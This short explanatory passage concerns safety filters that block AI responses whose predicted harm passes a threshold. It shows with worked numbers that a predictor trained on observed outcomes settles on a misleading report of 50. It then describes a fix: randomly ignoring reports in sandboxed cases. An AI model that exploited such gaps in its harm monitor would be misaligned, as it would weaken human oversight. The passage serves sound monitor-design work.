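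Sometimes no reported harm can match the harm that follows. Suppose a system blocks every response with a reported harm of 50 or more, and one response would cause a harm of 100 if allowed through. If the report is 100, the system blocks the response and the harm is 0. If the report is 0, the response gets through and the harm is 100. Both reports have a squared error of 10,000. A report of 50 has the lowest squared error, 2,500, even though the actual harm is then 0 and the blocked response would have caused a harm of 100.

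The developer can avoid this by defining the outcome as the harm that would occur if nobody acted on the report. In a random share of cases, the system ignores the report, hides it from readers and records what happens. Training on those cases alone makes 100 the correct report again. But to get that data, the system has to let through some of the responses it rates most dangerous, so this method is suitable only if a failure is tolerable or happens in a sandbox where it can't hurt anyone.
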